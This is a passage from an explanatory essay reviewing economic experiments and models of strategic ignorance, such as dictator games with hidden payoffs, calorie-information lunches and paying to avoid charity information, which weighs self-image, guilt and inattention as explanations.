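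This explanation fits most of the evidence, including Grossman and van der Weele's finding that some people pay to stay ignorant. It explains less well why some people look and then choose selfishly, as about 38% of those who look do in the pooled data. Anyone with even a little guilt to avoid would have done better to take A without looking. These people may feel no guilt and have clicked out of curiosity, or they may have hoped to find that A did no harm.

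Nyborg's evidence includes an experiment by Lazear and colleagues in which participants could share $10 with someone else. Most shared some of it. When the same people could instead take the $10 and leave the game, most left, including many who had been generous, and total giving fell by about half. A substantial number still left when leaving cost them money. Leaving didn't help them avoid any information, so they were presumably avoiding the obligation to share.

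### The calorie experiments

Thunström, Nordström and colleagues (2013), in *Strategic Self-Ignorance*, tested whether people also avoid information about harm to themselves. They invited 148 people in Stockholm to fill in a survey over lunch and offered them two ready meals, chicken with bulgur or roast beef with glass noodles. Everyone knew that one meal had 900 calories and the other 490, but not which was which. (It was the chicken that had 900.)

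After choosing a meal, the 55 people in the control group learned the answer. The other 93 had to take one of two folded sheets of paper, one with the answer and one blank. Everyone could then switch meals. Taking the blank sheet was no easier than taking the other, and people nearby could see which one a participant took. Even so, 54 of the 93 (58%) took the blank sheet.

The best test of whether this ignorance affected what people ate is among those who had first picked the high-calorie meal, since they had the most reason to change their minds. Those with a choice of sheets ate 676 calories on average, compared with 558 in the control group. Of these, people who took the blank sheet averaged 798 calories and people who took the sheet with the answer averaged 546. Comparing 798 with 558 is less informative, because people who don't want to know about calories may eat more in any case. The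 676 average avoids this problem because it includes everyone who had the choice.

The people who stayed ignorant of the calories indulged more, which Thunström and colleagues note is the opposite of what happens in Carrillo and Mariotti's model. They propose that people feel guilty when they eat more than they meant to, and that not knowing the calories dulls the guilt. Present-biased people overeat more, so they should have more guilt to avoid and should decline the information more often.

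The evidence for that last step is weak. The team estimated present bias from hypothetical choices between sums of money at different dates, and on average found none. Among all participants with complete data, those with more present bias were, if anything, slightly less likely to take the blank sheet. The relationship reversed and became strong only after the team dropped five people with extreme estimates, leaving 74 participants.

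A second experiment makes self-control look even less important. In *Strategic ignorance of health risk*, Nordström, Thunström and colleagues (2020) ran a similar lunch for 201 people in Copenhagen, measuring present bias with real payments and self-control with a questionnaire. This time 46% declined the information, and neither measure reliably predicted who declined.

The second experiment also had a group that received no information and had no chance to get it. Among people who first picked the high-calorie meal, those in this group ate 608 calories on average, those who could choose whether to know ate 585, and those who were told ate 458. Optional information therefore reduced intake by only 23 calories, compared with 150 when people could not avoid it. Indifference cannot fully explain this result. Nordström and colleagues point out that people who maximise expected utility turn down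 free information only if it would not change what they do, so giving it to them anyway should make no difference.

Their preferred explanation is that diners stay ignorant so that they can be optimistic about the meal and enjoy it without worrying. People who declined the information later guessed that their meal had 550 calories, while people who had never had the option guessed 650. This is another example of the first of the four failures, since the belief is pleasant in itself.

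That explanation is reasonable, but participants may also have formed their guesses before deciding whether to check. Someone already fairly sure she had picked the lighter meal had less reason to look. Participants also received no reward for guessing accurately, and some named figures that matched neither meal.

Why people avoid calorie information matters for policy. Showing them the calories may help if they stay ignorant because they lack self-control, but it may only make lunch less enjoyable if they have knowingly traded a little health for that enjoyment.

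### Explaining and redescribing

A defender of the theorem can answer all these cases in the same way. If learning the calories makes a diner feel guilty, then the information was not free, and she was sensible to refuse it. This answer is correct and saves the theorem, but it would work equally well for any refusal, so saying only that the information had negative value for the person who refused it just restates the refusal.

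In Carrillo and Mariotti's model, information can have negative value because people are present-biased, not because they have a taste for ignorance. The model is testable because researchers can measure present bias separately, and because it predicts that people will stop avoiding information once they can bind their future selves and that those who stay ignorant will abstain. The second prediction failed in the calorie experiments, so the model is probably wrong about lunch choices.

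The guilt model of the first calorie experiment explains less. It has a term for how much ignorance reduces guilt, and if that term is zero, nobody in the model gains by staying ignorant. The model also leaves open who will avoid information. Earlier research had found that women feel guiltier than men about unhealthy food, yet women in the experiment were 38 percentage points less likely to take the blank sheet. Thunström and colleagues' model can fit this result, because in it a person very prone to guilt may prefer to know and eat less, but it could also have fit the opposite result.

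Nyborg's model makes a testable prediction, that some people will pay to stay ignorant, and some dictators do pay. But a greedy dictator who fears her own sympathy would pay the same 30 cents as one avoiding guilt, so the payment can't be used to distinguish between the two motives. The model also assumes that people feel a duty to act on what they know but no duty to find out. Nyborg acknowledges that a more strongly duty-oriented person might also feel obliged to seek the information. Such a person would feel guilty about declining to look.

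## Ignorance as protection for self-image

Nyborg's assumption that ignorance prevents guilt needs defending, because a dictator who doesn't press the button knows that she chose not to. Grossman and van der Weele note that the judge in the Enron trial told jurors they could treat a defendant as knowing a fact if he had deliberately closed his eyes to it. If jurors can recognize that someone chose to be ignorant, that person should be able to recognize it even more easily.

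Grossman and van der Weele argue that people who avoid information recognize their ignorance as an excuse and still benefit from it. In their model, people think somewhat worse of themselves for avoiding the information, but they would think even worse of themselves if they learned of the harm and went ahead.

### Judging oneself by one's actions

The model is based on self-signalling, which means treating one's own actions as evidence of what kind of person one is. The psychologist Daryl Bem argued in 1972 that people have little direct insight into their own character and infer it from their actions, much as an outsider would. Bénabou and Henkel (2025), in *Identity as Self-Image*, review the economic research that grew from this idea and treat identity as a set of beliefs about one's own traits, values, goals and social ties. People protect these beliefs through their choices and how they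 handle information.

Bodner and Prelec turned self-signalling into an economic model in 2003 by dividing a person into two selves. One self knows how much she cares about others and makes the decisions. The other sees only what she learned and what she did, and forms an opinion of her from that. This second self could be her conscience, or her later self, who remembers what she did but not how she felt at the time. Grossman and van der Weele use the same division. It doesn't require an outside observer, so it can apply to the hidden-information experiment, where nobody else was watching.

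### The model

A person's utility is

u = a(θW − c) − kI + μE[θ | what was learned and done].

- a is 1 if she takes the generous action and 0 if she doesn't, and c is what the generous action costs her.
- W is the good that the generous action does for others. It equals w with probability p and is otherwise zero, and w is larger than c.
- θ is her type, the weight she gives to other people's welfare, on a scale from 0 to 1.
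- I is 1 if she looks before choosing and 0 if she doesn't, and k is the cost of looking.
- E[θ | what was learned and done] is the second self's best estimate of her type. This is her self-image, and μ measures how much she cares about it.

In the dictator game, the generous action is option B, and the conflict state is the one in which B helps the recipient. The game doesn't match the model exactly, because B would hurt the recipient in the aligned state, while the generous action in the model would merely do no good.

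A share ε of the population is purely selfish and cares about neither other people nor self-image. Everyone else is a social type with some θ between 0 and 1. Grossman and van der Weele assume that μ is less than c, so that nobody is generous for the sake of self-image alone.

Suppose that social types below some threshold θ* take A without looking, while those above it look and take B only if it does good. Let m₀ be the average type of the people who don't look, and m₁ the average type of those who look and then do the right thing. Someone who stays ignorant gets μm₀. Someone who looks and does the right thing gets the better image m₁ in both states, because taking A is innocent when B would do no good. She pays for generosity only with probability p, so her expected utility is

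p(θw − c) + μm₁ − k.

Setting the two equal gives the type who is indifferent:

θ* = [pc + k − μ(m₁ − m₀)] / (pw).

She could also look, learn that B would help, and take A anyway. Her second self would then conclude that she is purely selfish and give her an image of zero. Grossman and van der Weele partly assume this conclusion. When looking takes any money or effort, purely selfish people don't bother, so in equilibrium nobody knowingly does harm and the second self has no cases to judge by. The assumption that it would think the worst seems reasonable if a few selfish people do look out of curiosity.

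Ignorance protects a person's self-image because mildly generous people choose it as well as selfish ones, whereas only a purely selfish person would look and then knowingly do harm. *Self-image and willful ignorance in social decisions* (2017), the published version of the work, argues that ignorance also lets people keep believing they would have acted well if they had known.

In the model, that idea is true of people just below the threshold, who would change course if they found out and avoid finding out for that reason. Albert Speer, Hitler's armaments minister, described himself this way. He wrote that he had closed his eyes to the extermination camps from "fear of discovering something which might have made me turn from my course", though he had every reason to flatter himself.

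### A worked example

Suppose that B costs 1 and does 1.2 units of good with probability 0.9, and that people give self-image a weight of 0.6. One person in five is purely selfish, and the rest have types uniformly distributed between 0 and 1. The cost of looking is close to zero, but it still deters purely selfish people.

Social types above the threshold then average (1 + θ*)/2. Those below it average θ*/2, but the purely selfish, whose type is zero, drag down the image of everyone who doesn't look:

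m₁ = (1 + θ*)/2 and m₀ = 0.4θ*² / (0.2 + 0.8θ*).

Putting these values into the threshold formula gives θ* ≈ 0.51. The image of the ignorant is about 0.17 and the image of the informed is about 0.75. All of the purely selfish people and about half of the rest don't look, which is about 61% of people in total.

| Type | Utility without looking | Utility from looking | Choice if she learns that B would help |
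|---|---|---|---|
| 0.40 | 0.102 | 0.045 | A |
| 0.48 | 0.102 | 0.071 | B |
| 0.70 | 0.102 | 0.309 | B |

If the woman with type 0.40 doesn't look, she has an image of 0.17, which is worth 0.102 to her. If she looks, there is a 10% chance she finds that B is useless, and then she takes A and gets the good image without giving anything up. There is a 90% chance she finds that B would help. Taking B would then leave her with −0.07, even counting the good image, so she takes A and has an image of zero. Looking is worth only 0.045 to her on average, so she gains about 0.06 by not looking.

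The woman with type 0.48, by contrast, would take B if she knew that it helped, because knowingly taking A would be worse for her. But she would rather not face that choice at all, so she doesn't check whether B helps. She can then tell herself, truthfully, that she would have helped if she had known.

The second self makes no systematic mistake, so the average self-image across the population equals the average type, 0.4. Ignorance can't make people look better on average than they are, but it lets the less generous social types avoid choosing between paying for a good image and being taken for purely selfish.

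The guilt model assumed an extra penalty for knowing. In the self-image model, the penalty is 0.102 and follows from which people make which choices. Deriving the penalty is the model's main advance because it explains why chosen ignorance can serve as an excuse.

### Same preferences, different outcomes

The model also has a second equilibrium, in which only the purely selfish decline to look. Declining then marks a person as purely selfish and gives her an image of zero, so everyone who cares about self-image looks. With the numbers above, the ignorance rate in this equilibrium is 20% instead of 61%. Some social types still take A after learning that B would help, but enough of them do this to give them an image of about 0.29, compared with zero for the ignorant.

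Grossman and van der Weele say that only evidence can settle which equilibrium people play. This makes the theory much less predictive, because the same people facing the same payoffs may mostly look or mostly not look, so neither a high nor a low ignorance rate counts against it. Having two equilibria might help to explain why published rates vary so widely and why Hua's feedback about other dictators had an effect. But such an explanation is of little use unless it predicts which equilibrium a given experiment will produce.

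The worked example also does not reproduce the original puzzle. If everyone could see that B would help, as in the full-information baseline, types above 0.54 would choose B and 63% of people would take A. When B would help but people can choose whether to look, 61% take A. Hiding the facts makes people in the example very slightly more generous, because looking offers a small chance of a good image without a sacrifice.

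The model can reproduce Dana, Weber and Kuang's result only if some purely selfish people look at the information. Grossman and van der Weele prove that ignorance can be more common than selfishness is in the baseline if there are enough purely selfish people, most of them look out of curiosity, and social types care enough about self-image. Selfish people who look no longer lower the image of the ignorant, so ignorance becomes more attractive to everyone else.

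If all the purely selfish people in the example looked, 66% of people would take A when B would help, compared with 63% in the baseline. This 3-point difference is in the right direction but much smaller than the 15.6-point difference in the pooled data. The example's numbers are only illustrative, and other numbers might fit the data better.

With uniformly distributed types and selfish people who don't look, the ignorance equilibrium also requires B to be more than 50% likely to help, and the standard experiment sets that probability at 50%. At lower odds, some people would do better to look in the hope of good news and take A even if the news was bad. A population with fewer extreme types would relax this condition. Still, the model is more convincing as an account of how chosen ignorance can work as an excuse than as a prediction of how often people will use that excuse.

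### Looking before and after the choice

Because the ignorance rate alone isn't enough to test the theory, Grossman and van der Weele tested predictions about how that rate changes. In their first experiment, at the University of California, Santa Barbara, they repeated the original baseline and hidden-information treatment. In the baseline, 9 of 26 dictators (35%) took A. In the hidden-information treatment, 21 of 39 (54%) didn't look. Two more looked and knowingly took A in the conflict state, so 59% in total acted in a way that a person who wanted the fair outcome would not.

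A third group of 35 dictators chose before deciding whether to look. They entered one choice for the conflict state and one for the aligned state, and the computer carried out the one that applied. They could still click to find out which state it was, and only 9 of them (26%) didn't.

People who care only about outcomes should do the reverse and look more often before they choose, since the information is of no use to them afterwards. Self-signalling offers a simple explanation. A dictator who has written down what she would do in the conflict state has already shown what kind of person she is, so not knowing the state no longer protects her self-image.

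However, the model doesn't strictly predict the drop. After the choice, everyone in the model is indifferent about looking, so the model doesn't determine how many people stay ignorant. If most did, ignorance would be more common after the choice than before it. Grossman and van der Weele expected a drop because earlier experiments had shown that people are curious even about information that is of no use to them. The result therefore refutes purely outcome-based theories more clearly than it confirms self-signalling.

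The self-image explanation also differs from one version of the guilt explanation, in which people feel worse the surer they are that they have hurt someone, and the last step to certainty hurts the most. Grossman and van der Weele accept that guilt of this kind could make people avoid information. But of the dictators who chose first, 17 had chosen A for both states. Clicking could only tell them whether they had cost a stranger $4, so they should have left the button alone if they dreaded the answer, yet 12 of them clicked. Dictators who had chosen B for the conflict state and A for the aligned state clicked at almost the same rate (11 of 15), although they would have learned the state from their own payment anyway.

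The groups were small, and asking people to choose for each state may have changed how they thought about the game. Among those asked to do this, 54% chose A for the conflict state, compared with 35% in the baseline, although the difference could be due to chance.

### Paying not to know

In the second experiment, in Frankfurt, dictators chose between a selfish option that paid them €10 and another that paid them €6, while the recipient got €1 or €6. They had to click one button to see the recipient's payoffs or another not to see them. Looking was free for one group, a second group had to pay €0.50 to look, and a third had to pay €0.50 not to look.

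| | Ignorance costs €0.50 | Both free | Looking costs €0.50 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dictators | 33 | 36 | 32 |
| Did not look | 12% | 31% | 75% |
| Looked, found a conflict, took the selfish option | 13 of 19 | 8 of 13 | 3 of 6 |
| Did not look, or was knowingly selfish | 52% | 53% | 84% |

The 12% in the first column are the people who paid to stay ignorant, which neither selfishness nor concern for outcomes can explain. There were only four of them, and the 95% confidence interval for the share runs from 4% to 28%. One of the four then took the generous option, which fits poorly with the idea of paying for an excuse to be selfish. Grossman and van der Weele note that Cain and Dana (2012) independently found a minority willing to pay, which makes the result easier to believe.

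The charge for ignorance got more people to look but hardly changed how many acted selfishly. Of the 19 who found a conflict, 13 took the €10 anyway. In the model's ignorance equilibrium, only purely selfish people do this, and Grossman and van der Weele put their share of the population at between a fifth and a third. The price of generosity may explain the higher share here, since dictators had to give up €4 to bring the recipient €5, a much worse rate than in the original game. At that price, many people who care somewhat about others might rather accept a bad self-image than pay.

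The model also requires ignorant selfishness to look better than informed selfishness. To check this, Grossman and van der Weele asked 31 recipients to rate each possible course of action from 1 (very anti-social) to 5 (very social). They chose recipients because dictators might have judged their own behaviour too kindly.

| | Without looking | After finding a conflict |
|---|---|---|
| Took the selfish option | 2.55 | 1.77 |
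| Took the generous option | 3.55 | 4.61 |

Ignorance reduced both the blame for selfishness and the credit for generosity, as the model requires. But the observers were judging other people, and a dictator may judge herself more or less harshly. The judgements also cost the observers nothing, so they are only weak evidence about whether people would punish someone who chose not to know.

The dictators' own explanations give mixed support for self-signalling. Of the 11 who didn't look when looking was free, three wrote that they wanted to avoid a bad conscience and two that they wanted to avoid having to be nice, which fits self-signalling fairly well. But three dictators who had looked and knowingly taken the selfish option falsely reported that they hadn't known, presumably because they worried about what the experimenters would think, since they could hardly have hoped to fool themselves.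 An earlier and more direct test by Grossman had found no evidence that self-signalling drives giving. Exley and Kessler (2023) directly tested how much information avoidance is due to concern for self-image or social image.

### The demand for ignorance

Testing a single price of €0.50 gives little information about how strongly people want to stay ignorant. *The (In)Elasticity of Moral Ignorance* (Serra-Garcia and Szech, 2022) used nine prices and far more people. Each participant got an envelope that was equally likely to be empty or to hold a $10 donation to the Malaria Consortium, a charity that fights malaria in sub-Saharan Africa. Participants could take $2.50 or choose the envelope. They could open it before deciding, and there was no default.

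Every participant made this decision nine times, each time with a new envelope. Participants received $2 for opening the first envelope. This payment then fell in steps to zero and became a charge, which reached $2 for the last envelope. One decision, drawn at random, took effect.

Other participants played one of two versions without a charity, in which the envelope held either nothing or money for themselves ($10 in one version, $5 in the other). Opening the envelope is useful in both versions, because a participant can take the money if it is there and the $2.50 if it isn't. A risk-neutral participant should pay up to $1.25 to look.

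Serra-Garcia and Szech ran the experiment on Amazon Mechanical Turk and with participants from the Karlsruhe Institute of Technology.

| | Mechanical Turk | Karlsruhe |
|---|---|---|
| Average price paid to look, own $10 | $0.83 | $1.10 |
| Average price paid to look, charity | −$0.40 | $0.38 |
| Opened when opening cost 10 cents, charity | 18% | 47% |
| Opened when opening paid 10 cents, charity | 55% | 80% |

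On Mechanical Turk, people gave up an average of 40 cents to avoid learning whether they could help the charity. In Karlsruhe, the average participant paid to find out. Participants there cared more about the donation, and among those who opened an envelope and found one, at least 80% gave it at every price. Morally relevant information can therefore have negative value in one population and positive value in another, even in the same game.

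Paying people 10 cents to open the envelope, instead of charging them 10 cents, raised the share who opened it by more than 30 percentage points in both places. The increase was much smaller in the versions without a charity. Serra-Garcia and Szech conclude that small payments could greatly reduce moral ignorance.

The jump is weaker evidence of strategic ignorance than it may appear, because ordinary selfishness also produces a jump at zero. Someone who would keep the $2.50 whatever she found in the envelope would open it if paid 10 cents but refuse to pay 10 cents to open it, even if looking caused her no discomfort. About three-quarters of the Mechanical Turk participants in the charity version valued the $10 donation at less than $2.50, so many of them would have behaved this way.

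The people who gave up money to stay ignorant are better evidence. Among Mechanical Turk participants in an earlier version of the paper (Serra-Garcia and Szech, 2019), 69% left the envelope closed when opening it was free. About 45% of all participants still left it closed when doing so cost them 10 cents, about 30% when it cost $1, and about 15% when it cost $2. They weren't trying to save time, since opening the envelope took only two more clicks and those who paid to stay ignorant didn't finish any sooner.

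Some of this ignorance is error. In the versions without a charity, 25% to 34% of participants declined to open the envelope even though it was free and the information could only have increased their earnings. Serra-Garcia and Szech estimate that moral considerations accounted for about half of the ignorance in the charity version when looking was free.

They explain the rest with a simpler model than Grossman and van der Weele's, in which a participant enjoys the $2.50 less if she takes it after seeing a donation in the envelope. They estimate that the average Mechanical Turk participant values the $10 donation at about $2.00, and the $2.50 at about $1.80 if she takes it after seeing a donation. She therefore gives the donation if she opens the envelope and finds one. But she would rather leave the envelope closed and take the money, which is worth $2.50 to her, than open it, which is worth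 an average of $2.25. She would have to be paid 25 cents to look.

Not everyone who looks when paid to is like her. When opening the envelope paid 10 cents, about half of those who found a donation kept the $2.50. Compared with charging 10 cents, paying 10 cents raised the share of people who looked by about 37 percentage points. Among people with a full envelope, it raised the share who opened it and donated by only about 12 points. As in Frankfurt, making ignorance more expensive increased looking more than it increased giving.

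Appeals to social norms did even less to get people to look. In a separate group, 72% had rated it inappropriate to take the $2.50 without opening the envelope. Serra-Garcia and Szech told some new participants about this rating and told others that most people thought it right to look. When looking was free, 48% and 50% of these two groups looked, compared with 44% of people who got no message, a difference that could be due to chance. The message about what was inappropriate did raise the value people placed on the donation. But it may also have made selfish participants more eager to stay ignorant. The amount they would give up to avoid looking rose from 38 to 60 cents, although this too could be due to chance. Such a rise would make sense if the message made people feel worse about being knowingly selfish.

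The wish not to know seems to be partly a stable trait. About a week later, Serra-Garcia and Szech invited the same people to earn 15 cents by answering questions about how dairy farms treat cows and calves, and offered them a one-minute video with the answers. People were 5 percentage points more likely to watch the video for every extra dollar they had been willing to pay to look in the envelope. This held after controlling for how much they valued the donation, so generosity alone doesn't explain the link.

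None of this establishes that the discomfort of knowing comes from self-image. Serra-Garcia and Szech leave its source open in the published paper, and in the earlier version they doubted that self-image was responsible because participants made the same decision repeatedly. The order of the decisions makes this objection serious. Nearly everyone began by opening the envelope for $2, and about half of those who found a donation took the $2.50 instead. These participants had already seen what they would do, as had the dictators in Santa Barbara who chose before looking. If ignorance only protects self-image, the participants should have had little reason to give up money for it later. Yet as the payment for looking fell, many of them, mainly the selfish ones, gave it up to stay ignorant. Discomfort that returns each time a person turns down a donation she can see would explain this better.

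## Inattention and other motives for not looking

In both the guilt and self-image models, people avoid the information because they sense that they might feel obliged to act on it. But a high ignorance rate does not show that people want an excuse, because it also includes people who never think about the button, and they will probably choose selfishly too.

For a dictator who doesn't look, A is the better option because it pays her more and the recipient gets the same on average from either. As tho Pesch and colleagues point out, she will therefore tend to take A whatever her reason for not looking. She may have wanted an excuse, but she may also have been in a hurry or disliked weighing her own money against a stranger's, and the experimenter sees the same behaviour in each case.

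This objection also affects the comparison that made the original experiment so surprising, in which more people stayed ignorant than chose selfishly in the full-information baseline. Exley and Kessler (2023), in *Information Avoidance and Image Concerns*, argue that this gap can either understate or overstate the role of image concerns, meaning the wish to look good to oneself or to others. It may leave out selfish people who avoid the information to protect their image even though it would not change their choice, and it may include generous people who skip the click through haste or confusion rather than to find an excuse.

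### Taking away the dictator's own money

Exley and Kessler ran the hidden-information treatment alongside a version with one change. The dictator still chose between A and B, but the dictator's usual payoff went to a third participant.

In this control version, dictators have no selfish option to excuse. A dictator who wants to think of herself as fair can look and then pick the fair option without giving up any money. Image concerns might give her a reason to look, but they give her no reason to avoid looking. If fewer people stay ignorant in the control version than in the ordinary game, the difference estimates how much ignorance image concerns cause.

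Five of the six experiments took place on Amazon Mechanical Turk, and the fourth used students at the University of Pennsylvania. Participants in the fourth and sixth experiments played for the original dollar amounts, and the rest played for a tenth as much. Everyone first had to answer questions about the rules correctly.

| Experiment | Ignorance rate, dictator's own money at stake | Ignorance rate, only others' money at stake | Share of ignorance attributed to image concerns |
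|---|---|---|---|
| 1, online | 67% | 55% | 19% |
| 2, online | 72% | 55% | 24% |
| 3, online | 65% | 52% | 22% |
| 4, students | 62% | 41% | 34% |
| 5, online | 65% | 56% | 14% |
| 6, online, higher stakes | 72% | 51% | 29% |

The last column shows the fall in the ignorance rate as a share of the original rate, with small differences due to rounding. Exley and Kessler's 2021 version of *Information Avoidance and Image Concerns* covered the first four experiments, with 4,626 participants, and reported shares of 19% to 34%. The last two experiments brought the total to 6,421 participants and extended the range down to 14%. Pooling all six gives about 23%.

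Exley and Kessler warn against taking the exact percentages too seriously, and the fall in the fifth experiment was small enough that it could be due to chance. But the ignorance rate fell in every experiment, so image concerns probably cause some ignorance. They also seem to cause much less of it than the gap between ignorance and selfishness would suggest. Using that gap to estimate their effect would have attributed 40% to 56% of ignorance to image concerns in the five experiments with a baseline.

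People may pay less attention when none of the money is theirs. If so, the control version would have too many careless participants, and the estimated share due to image concerns would be too low. To check this, Exley and Kessler added a version to the fifth experiment in which the dictator received both payoffs. People should pay at least as much attention when all the money is theirs, so any error should now make the estimate too high. Yet 55% did not look, almost the same as the 56% in the first control version, and the estimated share due to image concerns was 15% instead of 14%.

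The 55% is remarkable because participants could earn more by looking. Taking A without looking would earn 90 cents on average, while looking and then taking the better option would earn $1.05. The participants who didn't look also seem to have guessed between A and B. If nearly everyone who looked took the option that paid more, those who didn't look must have split about evenly, although A visibly paid 10 cents more and the hidden amounts were the same on average. These participants had no reason to want an excuse, so inattention or confusion is the most likely explanation.

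But it also raises a doubt about the estimate. By the same calculation, nearly 80% of those who didn't look in the ordinary game took A, so fewer of them seem to have been guessing. If the control versions produced more careless clicking than the ordinary game, image concerns could account for more than 14% or 15% of the ignorance. Receiving two separate amounts may have confused people, or they may not have been more attentive when all the money was theirs.

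### Removing the conflict and forcing a choice

In the third experiment, Exley and Kessler removed possible reasons for not looking one at a time.

| Version of the game | Ignorance rate |
|---|---|
| Ordinary game | 65% |
| Both payoffs go to other people | 52% |
| Both payoffs go to other people, whose interests never conflict | 45% |
| As above, and participants must first decide whether to look | 20% |

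Making option A pay the first recipient 50 cents, the same as option B, removed the conflict. Participants never had to help one person at another's expense, and they had no reason to fear bad news, because the best available result was the same in both states. The ignorance rate fell from 52% to 45% in this experiment, which could be due to chance, and from 55% to 43% in the second. The fall is statistically clear when the two are combined. Some people seem to avoid looking because they dislike trade-offs or bad news, but probably not very many.

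Still, 45% didn't click, even though clicking could have helped a stranger at no cost to anyone. They were probably not all indifferent. When Exley and Kessler simply showed people these payoffs, 92% chose the option that was better for the second recipient.

The last change had the largest effect. When participants had to decide whether to look on one screen before choosing an option on the next, the ignorance rate fell by more than half. Exley and Kessler suggest several reasons. A confused participant may understand the question better when it stands alone. Someone clicking at random now reveals the payoffs half the time instead of a third. And a lazy participant can no longer skip a screen by choosing A or B immediately.

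This result helps explain the default effects in the original game. Forcing people to choose might reduce ignorance because openly choosing not to know is a poor excuse, or because it makes them notice that they can know. In the version with no conflict, nobody needed an excuse, so noticing this must be enough to produce a large drop in ignorance.

Grossman and Hua defend the excuse account by arguing that people readily click past the default when they don't need an excuse. That was true of the Santa Barbara dictators who had already chosen. But 41% to 56% of Exley and Kessler's participants didn't click even though ignorance gave them no excuse, which makes the defence less convincing. Grossman and Hua do accept that inattention, limited memory or short-sighted reasoning may explain a sizable portion of ignorance.

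Forcing dictators to decide whether to look had just as strong an effect when their own money was at stake. In the fifth experiment, it cut the ignorance rate in the ordinary game from 65% to 21%, about the same rate as in the version of the third experiment where an excuse would have been useless. In the conflict state, 40% of dictators who had to decide whether to look chose selfishly, compared with 39% in the baseline.

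Perhaps very few people want an excuse once they are paying attention. Or people may want one, but ignorance stops working as an excuse when they have to choose it so openly. Comparing the rates of selfish choices does little to show which interpretation is right, because only 46% were selfish in this experiment even without the forced choice.

### Following the same people through three settings

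Exley and Kessler compared different groups of people, so they could not tell whether a particular person who didn't look would have looked if her own money had not been at stake. Tho Pesch and colleagues could check this because their participants made choices with both visible and hidden payoffs in three settings over about ten days. The team designed the settings to leave progressively fewer reasons for not looking.

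- **Own money against a charity.** This is close to the original game, so people might not look because they want an excuse, dislike trade-offs or aren't paying attention.
- **Two charities with a trade-off.** One option gave more in total and the other divided the money more fairly. Nobody gained personally, so the wish for a selfish excuse drops out.
- **Two charities without a trade-off.** One charity received a fixed amount, and the other received more under one option than under the other. Only inattention should remain.

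The ignorance rates were 22.5%, 20.4% and 13.5%. The difference between the first two could easily be due to chance, while the third was clearly lower.

When people could avoid the information, generous choices fell by 12.1 percentage points in the first setting, and fair choices between the two charities fell by 12.5 points in the second. Even without a trade-off, choices of the better option fell by 5.7 points. Hiding payoffs can therefore change choices just as much when people have nothing to gain, so a fall in generosity in the original game is not enough to show that people were looking for an excuse.

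Under Exley and Kessler's method, image concerns would account for only 9% of the ignorance in the first setting, because the rate of ignorance fell by just 2 percentage points once the participants' own money was removed. But tho Pesch and colleagues could also see which participants had not looked in each setting. About two-thirds of participants looked every time. The table divides up the remaining third, and its last column gives each group's share of the ignorance in the first setting.

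| Did not look when choosing between | Likely motive | Share of the group | Share of ignorance with own money at stake |
|---|---|---|---|
| Own money and a charity only | Wanting an excuse | 30% | 41% |
| Own money and a charity, and two charities with a trade-off | Dislike of trade-offs | 14% | 19% |
| All three settings | Inattention | 24% | 33% |
| Two charities with a trade-off only | Unclear | 16% | None |
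| Other combinations | Unclear | 16% | 7% |

The estimate rises from 9% to 41% because the two methods treat the fourth group differently. People in this group looked in the first setting but not in the second, which raises the second setting's ignorance rate. When only the two rates are compared, they cancel out some of the people who avoided looking only when their own money was at stake.

Even so, the 41% includes people who may not have wanted an excuse. Of this group, 52% were generous when they could see the payoffs and selfish when they could avoid seeing them. They account for 21% of the ignorance in the first setting. Another 43% of the group chose selfishly both times. Some of them may have wanted to avoid feeling bad, but others may have had no use for information that wouldn't change their choice.

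The same reasoning weakens the study's most striking result, that 17% of participants were generous when informed but selfish when they could avoid knowing. About a quarter of them had looked before choosing selfishly. Many of the others also didn't look when they had nothing to gain from avoiding the information. Only about 5% of all participants fit the excuse account completely, because they avoided the information only when their own money was at stake and were generous only when they couldn't avoid it.

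These categories are rough, because each participant had only one chance to avoid information in each setting. Someone who always looks but was distracted one day could be counted as an excuse-seeker. Some participants skipped the click only when choosing between two charities, which shows that people can skip it just once without wanting a selfish excuse. Tho Pesch and colleagues doubt that these were lapses, since this group cared more about others than the suspected excuse-seekers did. They suggest that some preferred to leave a hard choice between fairness and the larger total to chance. Conversely, a person who wanted an excuse in the first setting but was careless in the other two would be counted as inattentive.

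Participants' answers to personality questionnaires give the excuse account some support. The 17% scored between the consistently generous and the consistently selfish on concern for others and proneness to guilt. This fits the self-image model, in which mildly generous people have the most to gain from not knowing.

The evidence for inattention is weaker than the label "inattentive" suggests. Tho Pesch and colleagues included conscientiousness and the tendency to form opinions as measures of attentiveness, but neither predicted who would fail to look in the third setting, whereas less concern for others did. Some of the people classed as inattentive may have understood the button but not cared enough to press it.

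### Are people who look more generous?

The main statistical argument for excuse-seeking comes from Vu's meta-analysis, in which people who chose to look were 7 points more generous than people whom the experimenters told. In the summary for SPSP, Vu reasons that if distraction or confusion alone caused ignorance, generous and selfish people would be equally likely to miss the information, so those who looked would be no more generous than anyone else. Vu concludes from the gap that some people look because they want to help, and that others stay ignorant partly because they want an excuse.

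The first conclusion seems right, but the second doesn't follow. Selfish people also have less reason to look if they don't care about the answer. In the Scientific American article *Why Some People Choose Not to Know*, Vu and her colleague Margarita Leib dismiss this possibility too quickly. They write that there would have been no real difference if confusion, laziness or even indifference had been the only cause of ignorance. That holds for confusion, as long as generous and selfish people are equally confused, but not for indifference, which is more common among selfish people almost by definition.

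A simple example can reproduce the pooled results even if nobody is seeking an excuse. Suppose that, if informed, 55 out of 100 people would be generous and 45 would be selfish. A third of each group, 18 generous people and 15 selfish ones, overlooks the button. Another 7 selfish people notice the button but don't press it, because the information wouldn't affect their choice.

In total, 40 people don't look. Of the 60 who do, 37 (62%) are generous, 7 percentage points above the original 55%. If nearly all of those who don't look take the option that visibly pays more, overall generosity falls by about as much as it did in the meta-analysis.

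A mixture of inattention and indifference would also produce the 7-point difference in the example, although some people may still want an excuse. The third setting in tho Pesch and colleagues' experiment suggests that such a mixture is realistic, because people who cared less about others looked less often even though they had nothing to gain from ignorance.

In their own reply to the meta-analysis, Tho Pesch and colleagues say that Vu's team inferred selfish motives because people who don't look tend to choose selfishly. They respond that anyone who doesn't look has reason to take the option that visibly pays more. This answers that inference well, but it doesn't address the 7-point difference.

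They also say Vu's team concluded that selfishness is the main cause of ignorance, a stronger claim than the team makes elsewhere. The abstract of *Ignorance by Choice* describes the evidence only as "consistent with" excuse-seeking. In Scientific American, Vu and Leib accept that some people may have unintentionally failed to click. In *Reluctant altruism* (2025), Vu and Catherine Molho list inattentiveness alongside guilt and shame as reasons people are generous in some situations and not in others. Both sides therefore accept that motives are mixed and disagree mostly about the proportions.

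### Motivated inattention and generous ignorance

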